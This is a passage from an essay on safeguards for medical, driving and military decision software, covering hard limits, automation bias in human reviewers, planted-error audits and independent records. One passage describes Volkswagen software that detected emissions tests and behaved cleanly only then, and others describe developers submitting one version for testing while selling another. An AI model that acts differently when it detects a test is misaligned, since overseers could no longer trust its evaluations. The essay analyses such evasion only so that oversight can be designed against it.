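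Limits are often easier to write in medicine. Utah forbids Doctronic's software to start new prescriptions, change treatments or renew controlled substances, and nobody has to understand the software to enforce this. Such limits don't ensure that a permitted renewal is right for the patient, but they cap the harm a mistake can do.

### A person who checks each decision

Many rules require a person to approve what the software recommends. This works only if the person notices when the software is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how 27 radiologists classified breast scans when given suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%.

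If software were wrong about 20 of 1,000 scans, radiologists who behaved like this would correct four to nine of the mistakes. They would also disagree with many of the software's correct answers. The experiment used fine categories that doctors often dispute, so these disagreements matter less than a missed cancer would. But when software is much more accurate than its reviewers, they can add more errors than they remove.

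The effect isn't always so large. Ibrahim and Hudson cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists abandoned their own correct judgements after seeing wrong advice from AI. The rate was 7%, and the pathologists' overall results still improved with the software. Ibrahim and Hudson add that non-specialists are the most likely to accept mistaken advice, and that opacity makes the problem worse because reviewers can't examine the reasons for a recommendation.

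A reviewer may also lack the facts needed to disagree. In the Doctronic pilot, the doctors judged renewals from the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about dizziness, a doctor reading the file would have no reason to suspect that the dose was too high.

Hospitals can plant mistakes to measure how much their reviewers contribute. Airport security systems already insert images of weapons into some luggage scans to see whether staff notice them. A hospital could mix wrong recommendations into the queue, without letting any reach a patient, and retrain the reviewers or replace the process if they missed most of them. The hospital would need to give reviewers enough time, which reduces the savings that made the software attractive. A company that pays reviewers for speed gets their signatures without a careful review, and can blame the person who signed if a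 patient dies.

### When the developer acts in bad faith

These safeguards are mostly designed for a developer that is biased but not dishonest. A dishonest one could do much more than choose flattering figures. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a company can collect millions of easy miles on empty roads. A dishonest developer could also withhold records of deaths, hire doctors who approve everything, or submit one version for testing and sell another.

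Volkswagen did something close to this with its diesel cars. Their software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution only then. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust fumes while driving the cars on ordinary roads. Their test worked because they measured the product as people used it, without the company's help and in conditions the software did not detect as a test.

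A dishonest developer can therefore get around any safeguard that relies on the developer's own reports. Agreement rates from company doctors would be worthless, and so would Rudin's reporting rule if nobody else could build the comparison model. Self-assessment under the AI Act would mostly restrain companies that fear an inspection.

Fixed limits can work if someone other than the developer enforces them. A pharmacy's computer can reject any dose above the legal maximum, whatever the developer's software recommends. Unannounced audits can also work if the auditor chooses the cases. If 5% of a system's decisions are seriously wrong, an auditor who examines 100 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one, provided the errors are recognisable. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is about 10%. Such an audit would therefore probably expose widespread abuse but miss rare fatal errors.

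To find rare deaths, investigators need records that the developer can't alter, like the insurance claims and bus cameras that helped outsiders check Waymo. A health service could create such records for diagnostic software by checking every patient the software had cleared against a national cancer or death registry a year later, and comparing the results with those of hospitals that don't use it. This would cost money and require care with privacy, and some cancers take longer than a year to appear, but it would find many of the missed diagnoses that no family connects with software.

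Liability only partly deters companies that act in bad faith. European law presumes against a company that refuses to produce evidence, so one that hides documents may lose its case. That presumption doesn't help when the company has too little money to pay, or has quietly destroyed the only record. Employees who can safely report wrongdoing may then be the best source of evidence, since someone inside the company usually knows about it.

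Secret military systems are the hardest case, because the government that uses the system also controls the records and the investigation, and often decides whether anyone can sue. Outsiders can count craters and compare satellite images, as they did after Minab, but they can't learn what an officer saw on the screen. Unless a legislature or court can force the army to show its records to someone outside the chain of command, no safeguard on this list provides the independent evidence that the fourth premise requires.
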